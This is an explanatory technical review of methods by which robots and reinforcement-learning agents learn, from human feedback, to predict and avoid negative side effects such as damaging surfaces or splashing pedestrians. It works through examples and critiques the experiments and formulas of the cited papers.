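With corrections, if people name one of the three safe moves at random, each safe move gets a label of 10 two-thirds of the time. Regression averages these labels and predicts about 6.7, which is too high but still lower than the 10 for east. Classification picks the most common label, so it predicts severe harm for all four moves, and the robot can no longer tell which one scratches the wall.

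Conflicts also arise when the features omit something that the harm depends on. Suppose the side-effect model no longer receives the type of surface. Every square where the robot pushes the box then looks the same. If 60% of the labelled squares are clean, 20% have a mild penalty of 5 and 20% have a severe penalty of 10, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

$$0.6\times 0+0.2\times 5+0.2\times 10=3.$$

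The model predicts 3 for every such square, with a mean squared error of 16. More labels or deeper trees won't reduce this error, because the remaining features don't distinguish clean squares from sensitive ones. A classifier would predict "no side effect" everywhere, since that is the most common class.

These predictions do not help the planner choose between routes of the same length. When the lengths differ, they can even lead it to prefer the harmful route. The table shows the total penalties for the ten-step route, which has four steps on a severely sensitive rug, and the fourteen-step route around the rug, assuming the robot pushes the box all the way.

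| Penalty | Across the rug | Around the rug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True penalty | 40 | 0 |
| Regression without surface type | 30 | 42 |
| Classification without surface type | 0 | 0 |

With regression, the detour looks worse because it has more steps. When one state in the agent's model corresponds to several real states of different severity, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty, which is 3 in this example. That might help a robot decide whether to push a box at all, but the robot can't use it to decide which way to push.

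A method can also treat missing features as a source of noise. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies agents trained in a simulator whose state representation leaves out something that matters in the real world. Its method models the resulting noise in the labels, and it predicted the agent's blind spots better than the baselines did. Modelling the noise can help an agent estimate how often a state is dangerous, but the agent still can't tell dangerous cases from safe ones if they look identical to it.

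### The experiment with missing features

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of missing features in both of their 2022 domains. In box-pushing, they removed the surface type, so the forest's only input was whether the robot was pushing the box. In driving, they removed the puddle and pedestrian features, leaving only the speed. They then compared human feedback and exploration again, and found that the missing features impaired both the agent's learning and its ability to reduce side effects. They present the results as curves and don't state the size of the loss in the text.

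Without the surface type, the robot has no useful basis for choosing a route, but a car that knows only its speed can still learn that driving fast sometimes causes harm and driving slowly never does. It could avoid every splash by driving slowly everywhere, but the journey would take twice as long. Suppose it has 30 squares to cross, four of them with puddles, and enough slack to slow down on four squares. Since it can't tell which squares have puddles, it might choose four at random, and would then slow down for a puddle only about once every two journeys.

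The same paper also compared feedback with environment shaping, in which a person changes the surroundings instead of training the agent. In one experiment, a car drove on a 25-by-15 grid with potholes, and its state contained only its location. Feedback failed to reduce the car's side effects, which the researchers attribute to the limited state. Shaping avoided the side effects after the person had observed ten of the car's planned journeys and evaluated all the available changes, such as filling potholes and lowering speed limits. Feedback also failed in a box-pushing test, but the researchers allowed no slack there, so the missing features were not the only obstacle.

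Location can partly substitute for a missing feature. If the forest received the robot's coordinates, it could learn that a certain rectangle of the floor is sensitive, even without data about rugs. It would need labels from around the rectangle's edges, and its predictions would be wrong as soon as someone moved the rug. A model based on surface type would still work if the robot could recognise the surface in its new place.

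### Who chooses the features?

In the experiments, the researchers chose features that match the harm almost exactly. The table includes the two domains from 2022 and the three simulations from Anand and Saisubramanian.

| Domain | Features given to the model | Cause of the side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box-pushing | Pushing the box, surface | Pushing the box over a sensitive surface |
| Driving | Speed, puddle, pedestrian | Driving fast through a puddle, worse near a pedestrian |
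| Navigation | Surface, puddle | Crossing grass, worse where there is a puddle |
| Vase | Vase, carpet | Breaking a vase, worse on a hard floor |
| Safety-gym Push | Carrying the box, wrapped, hazard area | Pushing an unwrapped box through a hazard area |

None of the models receives a long list of mostly irrelevant features, though a model used in a real house might. The researchers also left out the coordinates in every case, so the forest didn't have to learn that the harm doesn't depend on them.

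This choice is hard to reconcile with the problem the method is supposed to solve. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the agent's model lacks details unrelated to its task. A robot taking the shortest route doesn't need to know whether the floor is carpeted, so its model should not record this. Yet the state in the vase domain does, and in their study with a real robot arm, the state records whether an obstacle is fragile. Both states therefore include features that predict harms the designers are supposed to have overlooked.

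In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote that the method's effectiveness depends on how faithfully the state represents the world, and they assumed that side effects correlate with features in the state. The method in their 2022 paper requires a state that is "sufficiently rich to learn about" side effects.

The assumption is more reasonable for some robots than for others. A household robot may already classify floors to adjust its grip or speed, in which case it has the information and only has to learn the penalty. A warehouse robot that navigates by floor markers may have no information about spills or fragile goods. Collecting more feedback for that robot would be a poor use of people's time until someone adds a sensor or a feature.

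### Teaching a missing feature

A robot may be able to detect that its features are inadequate and prompt a person to teach it a new one. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, developed such a method for a robot arm. In their example, the arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot's reward is a weighted combination of features, such as the height of its hand above the table, but no feature measures the distance from the laptop.

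Like the arm in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, the robot first checks whether its existing features can explain the push. It uses the rationality coefficient $\beta$ as a measure of its confidence in those features. If the estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot infers that a feature is missing and requests feature traces.

To give a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, they start with the hand above it and move away until they are comfortable with the distance. A small neural network learns a function $\phi$ that assigns each state a value between 0 and 1. For two states $s$ and $s'$ on the same trace, the model gives the probability that $s$ has the higher feature value as

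$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

The network learns to give earlier states on a trace higher values than later ones. It also learns to give the starting points of different traces similar values, and likewise the end points. A trace with 39 states, the average length in the paper's comparison with demonstrations, gives 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410, plus 90 comparisons between starting points and between end points. The robot then adds $\phi$ to its features and returns to the original push to learn how much weight to give it.

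Bobu and colleagues tested six features, including the distance from a laptop, the distance from a person and keeping a cup upright. They compared the learned values with the true ones on 10,000 states the arm could reach, many of them far from the traces. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The learned version of the hardest feature, passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape.

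They also compared the method with learning a reward directly from demonstrations, in three tasks where one relevant feature was missing. The rewards learned from feature traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data and led to better motions. This may be because demonstrations mostly show good states, as when the careful person carries the box around the rug, whereas people deliberately include bad states in a trace.

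In a simulated study, 12 people who were new to the method each gave ten traces for three features. The features learned from their traces were much closer to the true ones than untrained features were, and did not differ significantly from an expert's ($p=0.096$), though the sample is too small to establish that the users were as good as the expert. All of them had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas an owner unhappy with a robot's behaviour would first have to work out which feature it was missing.

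The edge of a rug is an abrupt boundary, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find features with such boundaries cumbersome to teach. The network also needs the relevant information in its raw data. For example, no trace can teach the robot to stay away from a laptop if the data don't include the laptop's position. In the experiments, the data were 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, and the orientation of the robot's hand. Spurious correlations made it difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so the researchers used one or the other. They therefore still had to choose the inputs, though at a lower level than the features themselves. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to rewards learned offline and provides further evidence that learning features separately reduces the human input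 needed.

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but too little evidence about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. If an owner always keeps the box off the rug but passes the vase at many different distances, the demonstrations show clearly how much the rug matters but not how much the vase does. The robot explains in words what it is uncertain about and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or passive data collection. The robot can only ask about features it already represents, so it would not discover that the rug matters if surface type were not one of them.

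### Features from language and images

People can often name a missing feature more easily than they can demonstrate it. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model receives a demonstration and the robot's current reward, identifies the missing feature, and writes code to compute it. The robot then refits its weights and compares its new predictions with the demonstrations, repeating the process if other features are missing.

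*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses people's spoken or written corrections to repair three kinds of faulty feature set. The set may lack a relevant feature, include an irrelevant one, or represent something at the wrong level of abstraction. For side effects, a robot might record no surface type, track the rug's colour when colour doesn't matter, or distinguish rugs from bare floors when the owner cares only whether a surface is washable. The last fault would be hard to find from approvals alone, because they would look inconsistent. An owner who says "That rug is fine, it goes in the wash" identifies the missing distinction, but the robot still needs a way to tell washable rugs from the others.

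Cameras record far more than a short list of features, but a robot usually compresses its images before planning with them. A world model turns images into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers change when the robot acts. This compression can discard information about harm. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that different physical states can share a latent state, and that training a network to reconstruct images doesn't necessarily preserve information relevant to safety. The training objectives of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained vision model, don't necessarily preserve it either. The paper measures how much true safety varies among states that the network can't distinguish. This is the same problem as the rug without a surface type, where squares with penalties of 0, 5 and 10 all look alike.

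*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests how much this matters in a task where an action is hazardous if it makes a ball touch a wall or a block. The researchers compared the planner's own latent state with two others, one trained jointly and one trained for safety. They divided each into small cells and checked whether safe and hazardous actions fell in the same cell. Almost every safe action shared a cell with a hazardous one in the planner's latent state and the jointly trained state, but fewer than half did in the state trained for safety.

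They then trained a classifier on each latent state to block hazardous actions, and set the thresholds so that all three classifiers let through about 2% of the hazards. The classifier using the safety-trained state blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two. The researchers caution that these results apply to the classifiers they trained, and a better classifier might extract more from the planner's state. Even so, the experiment supports the concern that a representation designed for a task can be adequate for planning and still make it hard to separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

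The feedback can shape the representation. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) trains a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe and uses its errors to adjust the whole world model. If two images have different labels but similar latent states, training pushes those states apart. This is more flexible than a forest with fixed inputs. However, the network has far more to learn than the 24 combinations in the box-pushing room, so a few hundred approvals may not be enough.

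*AnySafe* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed for a new constraint. A user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the robot treats a situation as a failure if its latent state is similar enough to the image's, according to a calibrated threshold. An owner could, in principle, show the robot one picture of a box on the rug. The robot might then avoid the rug, or every room with similar lighting, depending on which situations it had learned to represent with similar latent states.

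## How can a model predict harm that depends on a whole sequence of actions?

The side-effect models described so far assign a penalty to each action in each state. This works for immediate side effects, such as dirtying a rug, but not for those that depend on earlier actions. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, give the example of a user who tolerates an occasional splash but objects when a car splashes pedestrians frequently. In their version of the driving problem, the harm is mild if the car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians nearby, for more than 25% of the route. If the car splashes water near a pedestrian, the harm for the whole route is classed as severe.

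The right penalty for a splash depends on the rest of the journey. Suppose a route has twelve steps. Three splashes away from pedestrians are exactly 25% of the route and cause no harm, while four cause mild harm. If each splash has a fixed penalty $p$, the total for three is $3p$. This should be zero, so $p$ must be zero, but then four splashes have no penalty either. A small positive penalty would discourage the fourth splash, but the car would also take detours to avoid the first three, even though nobody minds those. If the route had twenty steps, all four splashes would be acceptable because they would be only 20% of it.

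### Why not add a counter?

The designer could make the harm immediate by recording the relevant history in the state. The car's state would need one counter for steps and another for splashes. Without the counters, a 15-by-15 grid with two speeds has 450 states if the puddles and pedestrians stay put. For journeys of up to 30 steps, the two counters have 496 possible combinations, which raises the number of states to 223,200.

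The problem is worse in box-pushing, where Srivastava and colleagues count the harm as mild if the robot has dirtied 1–25% of the rug by the end of its task, and severe above that. The robot would have to remember which squares are already dirty, because a counter would count a square twice if the robot crossed it twice. A rug of 20 squares has $2^{20}$ patterns of dirt, so the number of states could grow by a factor of about a million. A planner that handles the original task easily may be unable to solve the enlarged one.

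The designer would also have to know in advance what to count, and every new counter would change a planning model that engineers have already tested.

### A controller that summarises the route

Srivastava and colleagues keep the planning model unchanged and add a finite state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. The controller moves from node to node as the car drives, and its current node summarizes the route so far. With seven nodes, the car's 450 states become 3,150 combinations of state and node, which the agent can use for planning.

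The controller receives a high-level observation of each step instead of the raw states. A labelling function produces this observation, a list of true or false statements, from the state, the action and the next state. For driving, there are four statements: the car is at a puddle with pedestrians nearby, it is at a puddle without pedestrians nearby, its speed is high, and it has reached the goal. Only 12 of the 16 combinations are possible, since the first two statements can't both be true. The researchers assume that someone supplies the labelling function along with the problem.

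Two sets of probabilities define how the controller works:

- $\delta(n\mid m,i)$ is the probability of moving from node $m$ to node $n$ after observation $i$.
- $\omega(c\mid m,i)$ is the probability that the route belongs to category $c$ (no harm, mild or severe) if it ends with observation $i$ while the controller is in node $m$.

The controller gives an empty output until the route ends, when it moves to a terminal node and outputs one category for the whole route.

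A simpler rule than the 25% one treats a single splash as acceptable, two or more as mildly harmful, and any splash near a pedestrian as severe. A controller for this rule needs a start node, a terminal node and four nodes between them, for no splashes, one splash, two or more splashes, and a splash near a pedestrian. The table traces a five-step journey.

| Step | What the car does | True statements | Node afterwards |
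| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Drives fast on dry road | High speed | No splashes |
| 2 | Drives fast through a puddle, nobody nearby | Puddle without pedestrians, high speed | One splash |
| 3 | Drives slowly through a puddle near a pedestrian | Puddle with pedestrians | One splash |
| 4 | Drives fast through a puddle, nobody nearby | Puddle without pedestrians, high speed | Two or more splashes |
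| 5 | Drives slowly on dry road to the goal | Goal reached | Terminal (output: mild) |

Steps 2 and 4 produce the same observation but lead to different nodes, which a penalty per action can't do.

In a learned controller, the moves are uncertain. Suppose each splash moves the controller to the next node with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.1. After step 4, it is in "two or more splashes" with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, in "one splash" with probability 0.18, and in "no splashes" with probability 0.01. The predicted category depends on all three probabilities.

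### Learning the controller from labelled routes

The training data contain each route's observations and category, but not the nodes, which exist only inside the controller. If the nodes were known, the agent could learn by counting. It would estimate $\delta(n\mid m,i)$ as the fraction of times the controller moved to node $n$ when observation $i$ occurred in node $m$.

Srivastava and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for data with missing parts. It starts with random probabilities and repeats two steps. It first uses the current probabilities to estimate which nodes the controller visited on each route. It then treats these estimates as fractional counts and recalculates the probabilities from them. After each round, the training labels are at least as likely under the new probabilities as under the old ones.

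The first step would be slow if the algorithm listed every possible path. With six nodes to choose from at each of ten steps, there are over 60 million. Instead, it makes one pass forwards through the route and one backwards. The forward pass calculates $\mu_m(t)$, the probability of reaching node $m$ at time $t$ given the observations up to then. The backward pass calculates $\beta_m(t)$, the probability of finishing the route with the correct label if the controller is in node $m$ at time $t$. For an observation $\sigma_{t+1}$ at the next step,

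$$\mu_m(t+1)=\sum_n \mu_n(t)\,\delta(m\mid n,\sigma_{t+1}),\qquad \beta_m(t)=\sum_n \delta(n\mid m,\sigma_{t+1})\,\beta_n(t+1).$$

The probability that the controller was in node $m$ at time $t$, given the whole route and its label, is then

$$\frac{\mu_m(t)\,\beta_m(t)}{\sum_n \mu_n(t)\,\beta_n(t)}.$$

In the five-step journey, the forward pass gives a probability of 0.81 for "two or more splashes" after step 4. Suppose a person has labelled the route mild, and the controller outputs "mild" with a probability of 0.8 from "two or more splashes", 0.3 from "one splash" and 0.1 from "no splashes". Multiplying these by the nodes' forward probabilities gives 0.648, 0.054 and 0.001, which sum to 0.703. The label therefore raises the probability of "two or more splashes" from 0.81 to $0.648/0.703$, or about 0.92.

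The second step updates the probabilities. Among the paths that were in "one splash" just before step 4, those that moved on have a total weight of 0.648 and those that stayed have 0.027. If this were the only route, the new probability of moving on after a second splash would be $0.648/0.675=0.96$, up from 0.9. With many routes, the algorithm adds the fractional counts from all of them before dividing.

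The algorithm has to learn what each node stands for, such as "one splash". It gives the nodes roles that make the labels more likely, but a bad random start can leave it stuck with a poor set of roles. Srivastava (2023), in the thesis *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, therefore runs the algorithm from ten random starts and keeps the best result. The work in each round grows with the square of the number of nodes, so doubling the nodes makes each round take about four times as long.

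### How accurately did the controllers predict harm?

Srivastava and colleagues trained controllers on 75 box-pushing trajectories and tested them on another 305. For driving, where the routes are longer and the rule is more complex, they used 300 for training and 1,155 for testing. They collected the trajectories by having the agent mostly follow its original policy, with some random actions. The table gives the percentage of test trajectories that the controllers classified correctly.

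| Nodes | Box-pushing | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| 6 | 69.0 | 74.3 |
| 7 | 86.0 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| 9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |

Most of the improvement comes between six and seven nodes, probably because smaller controllers have to use the same node for histories with different outcomes. The researchers chose eight nodes for box-pushing and seven for driving. Accuracy stops rising at nine nodes. Srivastava reports that planning with the nine-node driving controller also gave worse results and attributes this to overfitting, meaning the controller had learned accidental details of its training routes.

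The F1 score for severe box-pushing trajectories also rose, from 0.45 with four nodes to 0.83 with eight. This score runs from 0 to 1. Missed cases and false alarms lower it equally, although a user would usually prefer a false alarm to a missed severe harm.

These accuracies may be slightly too high. According to the pseudocode in Srivastava's thesis, the best of the ten runs is the one with the highest accuracy on the test set. The researchers also used the test scores to choose the number of nodes. A fair test would use trajectories that weren't used for either choice. With 305 trajectories, chance shifts an accuracy of 91% by about 1.6 percentage points in a typical sample, so picking the best run might add a few points, which is far too little to explain the rise from 67%.

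The training set of 75 trajectories needs only 75 judgements. So few are enough partly because the labelling function ignores location. Two routes through different puddles on opposite sides of the town can produce exactly the same observations, and the controller then gives them the same prediction. As with the state features in the earlier experiments, someone has already decided that speed, puddles and pedestrians matter and location doesn't. The test trajectories are "unseen" only in that they are new routes in the same domain, made of the same kinds of step.

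The controller's memory is also limited. On routes of varying length, a car can be any number of splashes above or below the 25% mark, and a fixed set of nodes can't track every possibility. In box-pushing, the labelling function receives one step at a time, so unless the state records the dirt, it can't tell whether the robot is crossing a clean square or one it has already dirtied. Eight nodes approximate these rules well in the tests, but longer or more winding routes might need more.

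### Learning the summary as well

A neural network can replace both the controller and the handwritten labelling function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) uses a recurrent network, which processes a trajectory one step at a time and updates a list of numbers summarising the steps so far. At each step, the network uses this summary $h_t$, the state and the action to estimate the probability that the step is safe. The product of these probabilities is the predicted probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so one very low value is enough to mark it as unsafe.

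They tested the method on simulated robots with rules about recent behaviour. One robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. Others could spend at most three of the last 20 steps (15%) outside a safe zone. The network classified about 97–99% of trajectories correctly. An agent that couldn't use the summary when choosing its actions followed the rules less well in three tasks, because it couldn't tell whether it had already used up its three steps outside the zone.

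The network needs a lot of data. Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories per task and labelled them with a script, along with shorter pieces of the same trajectories. A person who took ten seconds to label each full trajectory would need over 1,100 hours. The controller for driving used 300 trajectories. The tasks differ too much to compare accuracy directly, but the gap suggests how much work the handwritten labelling function saves. The network is worth the extra data only if a program can supply the labels, or if nobody knows which high-level observations matter.

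### Spreading one judgement over many steps

Whole-trajectory labels are also useful for immediate harms, because it is easier for a person to reject a whole drive than to judge each of its 500 steps. The agent must then work out which steps made the trajectory unsafe, a problem called credit assignment. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe, regardless of what came before. An evaluator watches a trajectory, which the researchers can divide into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

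In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. But this product shrinks too quickly as segments get longer. If every step has a 99% chance of being safe, a 500-step segment has less than a 1% chance. When Chirra and colleagues trained a network directly on such products, the corrections to the network either vanished or became enormous.

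They therefore copy the label of each segment to every step in it and train an ordinary classifier on the result. Many of the copied labels are wrong, because most steps in a rejected drive are harmless. But an unsafe step only ever appears in rejected segments, while a safe one usually appears in both kinds. If a pair of state and action occurs $g$ times in accepted segments and $b$ times in rejected ones, the ideal classifier estimates its probability of being safe as

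$$\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

The agent treats the pair as unsafe if this estimate is below one half. Suppose driving on a stretch of dry road occurs 80 times in accepted segments and 20 times in rejected ones. Its estimate is 0.8, so the agent correctly treats it as safe. The square just before a puddle might occur 10 times in accepted segments and 30 times in rejected ones. Its estimate is 0.25, so the agent avoids it, although the square itself is harmless and appears in rejected segments mostly because cars usually hit the puddle next.

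With correct labels and enough data on every pair, the ideal classifier can overestimate harm but never underestimates it, so a policy that keeps the predicted harm within a limit also keeps the true harm within that limit. A trained network only approximates this classifier, so it doesn't have this guarantee. Overcaution can also persist, because an agent that avoids a harmless area collects no feedback there to correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the overly cautious policies they found when the agent kept only its recent feedback.

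To limit the number of questions, the agent asks only about novel trajectories. It groups similar states and counts a trajectory as novel if it contains enough states unlike any in the earlier feedback. As its policy stabilizes, it encounters fewer new states and asks less often.

### What the experiments with copied labels found

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on eleven simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. In seven of the robot tasks, which restricted a robot's position or speed, the evaluator gave one label for an entire episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. In one of these, a robot earned reward for circling but had to stay between two boundaries. With the method, it broke this rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 11.4% and 35.2% for two methods that imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones. In another, a simulated cheetah broke its speed limit on 0.06% of steps. It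 earned a total reward of 2,113, compared with 2,787 for the best run of an agent given the true measure of harm for each action.

In seven of the eleven tasks, the method came within about 80% of the best run with known costs. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers averaged their own results over six runs and compared that average with a best run. The two imitation methods received feedback on every one of tens of thousands of trajectories, while the new method needed about 650 to 4,200 whole-episode labels per task.

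Whole-episode labels were not enough for the other four robot tasks, in which the robot had to avoid obstacles. A collision lasts only a few steps, so a label for 1,000 steps gives little information about where it happened. The evaluator therefore had to judge every step. In the task with the most feedback, the agent presented about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, which required nearly eight million judgements. The driving scenarios also needed a label for each step, because an untrained car drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe. A script supplied all these labels from the true costs. Chirra and colleagues name tests with real people as a next step.

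The method can spread a judgement about a whole history over its individual steps, but it can't represent a harm that depends on the history. Suppose an evaluator ignores the instructions and accepts drives with one splash but rejects drives with two. With 100 one-splash drives and 40 two-splash drives, 100 splashes occur in accepted drives and 80 in rejected ones. The estimate is 100/180, or 0.56, so the agent treats every splash as harmless. With 60 two-splash drives, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the agent treats every splash as harmful. The result depends on the mix of drives, and neither result matches the evaluator's rule.

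Chirra and colleagues allow a limit on the total number of unsafe steps, so an agent could in principle learn which steps are splashes and then accept one per drive. But the method doesn't learn the limit from the labels, so someone has to supply it. The limit also applies to the average over many drives, so a car that makes no splashes on half its drives and two on the other half would satisfy a limit of one.

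### Blame that depends on what came before

Several newer methods spread labels in other ways and use recorded trajectories, so the agent needn't try harmful behaviour while it learns. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) divides the cost of a rejected trajectory among its steps so that the shares add up to the original label. A rejected drive of 40 steps then has a total cost of 1, whereas copying the label to every step would give it a total of 40. *OSIL* (2026) needs only a few trajectories that people have marked as bad and a larger unlabelled collection. It trains a cost model to give the bad ones a higher total cost.

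*SafeMIL* (2025) also learns from a few bad trajectories, but it compares groups of them with unlabelled groups. When it uses short pieces of trajectories to save computation, a piece that contains only good behaviour may count as bad because it came from a bad trajectory. The paper argues that this does little damage if the groups are large enough, because the bad group will still be worse on average.

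Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, combine credit assignment with a learned summary of history. Their network estimates the probability that a trajectory has not yet become unacceptable by step $t$. The credit for a step is the factor by which this probability changes:

$$\hat P_t^{\Delta}=\frac{\hat P(\text{no violation by step }t)}{\hat P(\text{no violation by step }t-1)}.$$

A value near 1 means the step added little harm, and a value near 0 means it probably caused the violation. Suppose one splash is acceptable but two are not. The first splash might lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.95, a factor of 0.97, and the second might lower it from 0.95 to 0.19, a factor of 0.2. The second splash accounts for nearly all of the drop, even though both are the same action in the same kind of state.

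Low and colleagues multiply the factors to get a prediction for the whole trajectory, and train that prediction directly on people's verdicts. They keep the calculation stable by adding the factors' logarithms and limiting how far any one step can lower the total. Unlike Chirra and colleagues, they don't need to know the limit on total harm, because the network learns from the labels where acceptable behaviour ends. A person can also label a trajectory at several points. If it is acceptable after 20 steps but not after 40, the violation must have occurred between those points.

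The researchers tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, using verdicts calculated from hidden costs. It needed far fewer labels than a comparison method with equally little information, and it was competitive with methods that knew the costs or the limit. It also tolerated moderate to high noise in the labels. The researchers also ran a small study with human feedback. They caution that the credits are a substitute signal for training and don't necessarily recover the true harm of each step.

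The method assumes that a violation is permanent, so the predicted probability can only fall as the trajectory continues. This suits a limit on the number of splashes, but not the 25% rule. A car that splashes on its first step has splashed on 100% of its route so far, but a long dry stretch can bring it back within the limit. The same problem arises with a robot that spills water and then mops it up. A finite state controller can handle the spill with one node for a wet floor and another for a dry one, because it classifies the trajectory only at the end. However, its labelling function has to include both spilling and mopping.

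## Which situations should the agent ask about?

A side-effect model learns only from the situations that people have judged, so the choice of questions limits what it can predict. Suppose a floor has three types of surface, and one of them covers 5% of it. If the robot asks about 20 squares at random, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of them has this surface, and the model then has to estimate its penalty from the other surfaces. If the robot instead sorts the squares by surface and asks about one from each group, it covers the rare surface with only three questions.

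Researchers have tried asking where earlier predictions were wrong, inventing situations for people to judge, and asking directly what the robot may change.

### Asking where earlier predictions were wrong

Anand and Saisubramanian described their method, adaptive feedback selection, in a 2024 preprint and published an extended version, with studies of real users, in February 2026. In each round, the robot picks a batch of states and a feedback format, asks the person for feedback, and retrains its random forest on the answers.

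To pick the states, the robot first groups them by their features with k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that puts each state in the group with the nearest centre. The grouping ignores location, so two squares of grass at opposite ends of a park can be in the same group. In the simulated city, a square is concrete, dry grass or grass with a puddle, and the researchers used three clusters, enough for one per type.

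The robot then measures how wrong its predictions were in each cluster. For every state it asked about, it calculates what share of the actions the labels put in each category (no side effect, mild, severe), and what share the forest had predicted. It compares the two with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)=\sum_{l}\hat p(l)\,\log\frac{\hat p(l)}{\hat q(l)}.$$

Here $\hat p(l)$ is the share of actions labelled $l$ and $\hat q(l)$ is the predicted share. The divergence is zero if the shares are equal, and large if the labels contain a category to which the forest had assigned a very low probability. The robot compares the new labels with the forest's predictions from the previous round because, after retraining, the forest will mostly reproduce the new labels, which would hide its earlier mistake.

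In the researchers' example, a forest predicts that four actions are safe, but the person disapproves of one. The predicted shares are (1, 0, 0) and the labels' shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25). The formula divides 0.25 by zero, so the divergence is infinite. The program has to replace the zeros with some small number, which the published formulas don't include. The divergence depends on the number chosen. It is 0.60 with predicted shares of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 1.17 with (0.998, 0.001, 0.001).

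False alarms produce much smaller divergences. If the forest predicts one severe action out of four and the person says that all four are safe, the divergence is 0.29. The robot will therefore ask more questions where it missed a harm than where it wrongly predicted one, which seems the right priority for side effects.

A more serious weakness is that the shares don't record which action is harmful. Suppose the forest predicts that only moving north is severe, but the labels show that only moving south is. Both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero even though the forest is wrong about two of the four actions. The shares also include actions that nobody has judged. The worked example counts these as safe, while the 2026 pseudocode starts them with random labels, which would add noise to the measure.

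The divergences determine how many states the robot takes from each cluster. Suppose the average divergence is 1.2 in the first cluster, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so if the robot can ask about ten states, it takes 6, 3 and 1. The algorithm rounds down, but always takes at least one state per cluster, and takes any remaining states from the cluster with the highest weight. Weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1 would therefore also give 6, 3 and 1. Because of the minimum of one, the robot keeps checking clusters with low divergence. Within a cluster, it picks states at random.

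### Choosing how to ask

The robot uses one format for the whole batch. It needs to know in advance how likely the person is to answer in each format $f$, written $\psi(f)$, and how much time or effort an answer costs them, $C(f)$. An expert can supply these numbers, or the robot can ask for them before training starts. The 2024 preprint gives the rule for choosing a format as

$$f^*=\arg\max_{f}\;\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\cdot C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}.$$

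The 2026 rule combines the same quantities. $V_f$ is the average divergence between labels and predictions the last time the person answered in format $f$. The square root is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used. In it, $t$ is the current round, $n_f$ is the number of times the person has answered in format $f$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Anand and Saisubramanian call $V_f$ the information gain and say that the rule favours formats with a high gain. But the rule has $V_f$ in the denominator, so it favours formats with a low gain. For two invented formats, the table compares the first part of the rule as written with a version that has $V_f$ in the numerator.

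| Format | Chance of an answer | Cost | $V_f$ | Score with $V_f$ in the denominator | Score with $V_f$ in the numerator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Correction | 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The rule in the preprint would choose approval, and the other version would choose correction.

Moving $V_f$ to the numerator wouldn't fully solve the problem, because $V_f$ compares the labels with the forest's predictions after retraining. A low value means that the forest reproduces the labels, which may be because the format gives clear, consistent answers or because the answers only confirmed what the forest already predicted. A high value may mean that the format produces contradictory labels, as rankings of two safe actions can. The drop in divergence from before retraining to after it would better measure what the robot learned. The fraction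 is also undefined at the start, when every $V_f$ is zero.

So the experiments can show whether the whole procedure works, but they are poor evidence that it works by choosing the most informative format.

### Results in simulation

The researchers tested the method on the navigation, vase and box-pushing tasks, with a program answering in place of a person. They compared it with always using the format that took the person the least effort, always using the one the person was most likely to answer, and choosing states at random. They also compared it with reward inference, a method from Ghosal and colleagues that picks a format according to how rational the person seems in each.

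Adaptive selection led to side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of all these alternatives. The robot could also stop asking once the divergence fell below a threshold. It then used less than its full query budget of 400 units and did about as well as when it used the whole budget.

Avoiding side effects made the tasks take longer. The table gives the average cost of completing each task with a budget of 400, where each move costs one unit. The "full knowledge" agent knows every penalty, and the "no learning" agent ignores side effects.

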